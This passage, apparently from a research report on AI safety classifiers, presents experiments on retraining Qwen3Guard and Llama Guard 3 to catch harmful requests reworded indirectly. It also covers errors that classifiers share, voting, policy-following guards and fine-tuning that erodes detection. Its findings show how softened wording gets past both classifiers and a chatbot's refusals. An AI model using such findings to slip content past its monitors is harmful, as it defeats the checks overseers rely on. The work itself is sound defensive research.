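Karne next fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The chatbot answers 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. The table gives averages over three seeds, with each threshold reset to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. "Three wordings" means the training data contained the indirect, direct and blunt versions.

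| Training examples | Answered indirect requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Harmful prompts caught in 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3Guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
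| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, plus harmless ones with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The classifiers that caught 42% and 98% trained on the same 450 harmful requests and the same number of examples, so the difference came from the variety of wording. Lowering the threshold instead would have worked less well, because the original Qwen3Guard caught only 68% of the answered indirect requests even when it flagged 10% of ordinary harmless prompts.

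Rewriting only the harmful requests meant that every indirect example was labeled "harmful", and the classifier began to flag 16.1% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings reduced this to 1.1%, but recall on answered requests fell from 98% to 89%.

The classifier also began to flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words, even without the rewrites, probably because none of the harmless training examples contained such words. Karne added 450 harmless examples that did, again in three wordings, which reduced these false positives from 9.4% to 6.8%. Penalizing the classifier for scoring harmless examples differently from the original Qwen3Guard reduced the false positives further, to 4.8%. Recall on answered requests hardly changed, but the classifier caught only 23% of persuasion attacks, down from 36%.

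Hard negatives, harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, are the more common remedy for false positives. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench. This barely reduced the false positives on alarming words, and the classifier caught only 4% of persuasion attacks, down from 36%. OR-Bench prompts tend to approach harmful topics indirectly, and all of them are labelled harmless, so the classifier learned to treat that style as a sign that a prompt was harmless. When Karne added them to the harmful requests in their original wording, the classifier caught only 4% of answered indirect requests, far fewer than before any fine-tuning. A style stops influencing the classifier's verdict only when the training data includes it under both labels.

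Karne repeated the main versions with Llama Guard 3, using the same examples, settings and seeds. After training on harmful and harmless requests in three wordings, Llama Guard 3 caught 90.5% of the answered indirect requests, compared with 88.9% for Qwen3Guard. But it flagged 29.6% of harmless prompts with alarming words, while Qwen3Guard flagged 9.4%. The extra harmless examples and the penalty reduced these rates to 13.3% for Llama Guard 3 and 4.8% for Qwen3Guard. The labels corrected both classifiers' tendency to miss indirect requests, which they targeted, but left a large difference in how often the classifiers flagged harmless prompts with alarming words. Both models were already safety classifiers, so that difference may come from their earlier labels as well as from pretraining.

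### Agreement between classifiers can be a shared mistake

The four classifiers in Karne's first experiment come from four model families, but all rely on plain wording. Agreement between classifiers with different base models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

The published counts show how misleading agreement between classifiers can be. Gemma 4 refused 344 of the requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of these and Qwen3Guard missed 245. The two classifiers agreed on 258 of the 344, and both were wrong on 240 of those. People who reviewed only the disagreements would have seen 86 requests and none of the 240 shared misses. The proportion of shared misses would be much lower on ordinary prompts, because these are all requests that Gemma 4 also failed to refuse when they were softened.

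Correlating the two classifiers' mistakes would not have given much warning either. They shared 240 misses, only slightly more than the roughly 229 expected if they had missed requests independently. A correlation can reveal a shared cause only if that cause varies enough within the test set, and here it hardly varies because all 344 requests have softened wording. Suppose instead that half the test requests were blunt and half indirect. With the flag rates in the first table, and independent mistakes within each half, the classifiers would share misses on about 26% of the requests, compared with only 14% predicted from their overall miss rates.

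*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports what may be another shared error. Adding harmless Wikipedia documents to a prompt tended to shift several classifiers' verdicts towards "safe". This reduced false alarms on harmless questions but also made the classifiers miss harmful ones. Contrastive tests with human labels could reveal such errors.

### More labels, votes and human review

Extra labels help most when they cover combinations of cues that the existing labels lack. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 general preference comparisons to nearly close the gap between two reward models, whereas Karne's 450 harmless requests with alarming words had a large effect because they targeted one confusion. Increasing their number to 1,500, without the penalty, lowered the false positive rate only from 6.8% to 6.7%.

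A vote between classifiers with different base models can remove errors that only one of them makes. In the invented audit, only the classifiers built on C usually flagged the victims' requests, so a majority vote of A, B and C would usually allow them. But voting can make a shared error more likely. If three classifiers each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a prompt, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If a shared leaning raises that chance to 80% for each classifier, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same limit in ensembles of reward models.

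Karne tried a different combination, which blocks a prompt if any classifier flags it. This rule needs stricter thresholds to keep the total false positive rate at 1%. Karne tested every pair of seven monitors: the four classifiers and three monitors that use the chatbot's hidden state. The best pair missed 163 of the 344 requests and all seven together missed 184, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. Averaging two monitors' rankings did better than the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133.

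Sending contested prompts to people is a good use of limited time, but it misses errors that the classifiers share. The process used to label training data in *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) had the same limit. An automated tool labelled each text twice, under two phrasings of the same policy, and people checked only the texts whose labels differed. If the tool made the same mistake both times, nobody reviewed it. An audit already includes a random sample of uncontested prompts. Karne's results suggest also reviewing prompts that every classifier passed and the chatbot then answered.

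### Classifiers that read a written policy

Most safety classifiers learn a fixed policy from their labels. A company can instead give the classifier the policy along with each text, then correct unwanted verdicts by editing the policy. This works only if the classifier follows the written policy even when it conflicts with tendencies from its base model or earlier labels.

To train DynaGuard for this, Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models and combined them into 40,000 policies. Language models wrote a conversation for each policy, and GPT-4o checked the conversation against one rule at a time, which is easier than DynaGuard's task of deciding whether it breaks any rule in the whole policy. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 on 40,000 of these conversations and 40,000 examples from ordinary harm datasets, then used reinforcement learning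 on another 11,000.

| Model | New policies, F1 | Six safety test sets, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, before fine-tuning | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

The first column covers 543 handcrafted conversations whose rules don't appear in the training data. Ordinary harm labels contribute little to a classifier's ability to apply new rules. Qwen3 4B scored 33.3 on these conversations after training only on ordinary harm labels, and 75.4 after training only on the policy data. Some of the test policies allow content that classifiers often treat as harmful, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting, but the overall score combines these with many other kinds of test.

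DynaGuard did much worse in a later benchmark. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations at three levels of difficulty. Policies at the easiest level have independent rules, those at the middle level add exceptions and conditions, and those at the hardest level restate everything in invented concepts, so familiar ideas about harm don't help. The score is roughly the share of conversations in which a model identifies nearly all the broken rules and flags few others.

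| Model, judging one rule at a time | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 69.9% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 65.3% | 64.7% | 27.2% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 17.1% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The low scores partly reflect a strict measure. A model that judged 95% of rules correctly, with independent mistakes, would get all 16 rules in a typical simple policy right only 44% of the time. The differences between levels are more informative than the scores themselves. DynaGuard failed with only exceptions added, while gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions well but lost more than half its score when the concepts were unfamiliar. This suggests that even a model that applies policies well relies heavily on familiar concepts, although the hardest policies are also somewhat longer, which may explain part of the drop.

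Invented concepts don't directly contradict a model's usual notion of harm. The clearest tests of direct contradictions use images. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same images under five policies, the most lenient of which allowed every image. Under that policy, the image safety classifier QwenGuard 7B passed only 16% of the images, while the general model Qwen2.5-VL 7B passed 47%. Llama Guard passed all of them, but it was probably flagging almost nothing, because it also scored zero under three of the four stricter policies. When Piao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on the lenient policy alone, it also passed every image under that policy and scored zero under the other four.

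*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure and a promising remedy. Its benchmark pairs 265 images with policies that allow or block them, and one of its scores gives credit only when a model changes its verdict correctly as the policy changes. Six specialized safety classifiers scored between 1.6 and 10.5. Training Qwen2.5-VL 7B on pairs of policies, one allowing an image and the other blocking it, raised its score from 4.8 to 72.1. It scored 70.4 on policies whose definitions were absent from training. This training uses the same principle as Karne's experiment, since each image appears under both labels and can't predict the verdict by itself.

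Chakrabarti and colleagues applied a similar idea to text by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on strict and lenient policies that give the same text opposite labels. On hate speech under policies held out of training, the classifier had an F1 score of 91%, compared with 74% for Llama Guard 3. On an outside hate speech dataset, the scores were 84% and 83%. The larger advantage on the first test may come from following varied policies, but the same labelling procedure also produced both the training and test labels. The method needs policies clear enough for independent readers to reach nearly the same verdicts, and such policies may be difficult to write for subjective harms.

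*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that classifies a new post by finding similar past cases in a library and taking a vote of their labels, so it doesn't rely on a model to interpret the policy. When the policy changes, moderators edit the library without changing the models. This makes the labels easy to correct, but the model that selects similar cases could still be biased by its own training.

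### Checking the correction and later updates

A developer can test a correction by comparing the classifier before and after it, using several seeds and resetting the thresholds to give the same false positive rate. The test should include contested prompts not used in the correction, and prompts in the same style that deserve the opposite verdict. It should also cover other topics, because Karne's hard negatives did most of their damage on kinds of attack they were not meant to affect. A control classifier, fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary examples, shows how much of the change comes from further training alone.

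If the leaning came from the base model, the excess disagreement between base models should also shrink. Less disagreement does not by itself show that the classifiers improved, because two classifiers can learn the same new mistake. When Karne rewrote only the harmful requests, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 both caught nearly all indirect harmful prompts but also began to flag 16% and 38% of indirect harmless ones, respectively. In the invented audit, the company should therefore check that the classifier built on C passes new requests from victims and still flags real threats that use similar words.

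Later fine-tuning can undo a correction even if the training data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three safety classifiers on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Granite Guardian's refusal rate on 20 harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%.

The size of these losses is uncertain because Hossain and colleagues looked for refusal keywords in the output, which suits a chatbot better than a classifier. By this measure, the original Llama Guard 3 caught only 5% of the prompts, and 15% after the same fine-tuning. Hidden-state measurements give the finding some support. The distance between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts shrank by 19% in Llama Guard 3 and 28% in WildGuard. In Granite Guardian it fell to zero, which suggests a complete loss of detection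 but could also mean that the training run failed. Penalizing changes to the parts of the hidden state that separate the two kinds of prompt restored Granite Guardian's refusal rate to 75%, but WildGuard's only to 20%.

Karne's experiment, which measures detection better, supports the same warning because the hard negatives that nearly eliminated one classifier's recall were all harmless prompts. In an earlier version of the experiment, the harmless training examples came from a different source than the prompts used to set the threshold. In that version, the threshold rose above 0.99, and the classifier trained on requests in their original wording did worse than the one with no extra training.

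Developers should therefore repeat the audit and set a new threshold after every update, even one that adds only harmless examples. They should also repeat the audit after changing the base model. Labels that correct a leaning in one model may leave a different problem in the next, as the false positives of Llama Guard 3 show.
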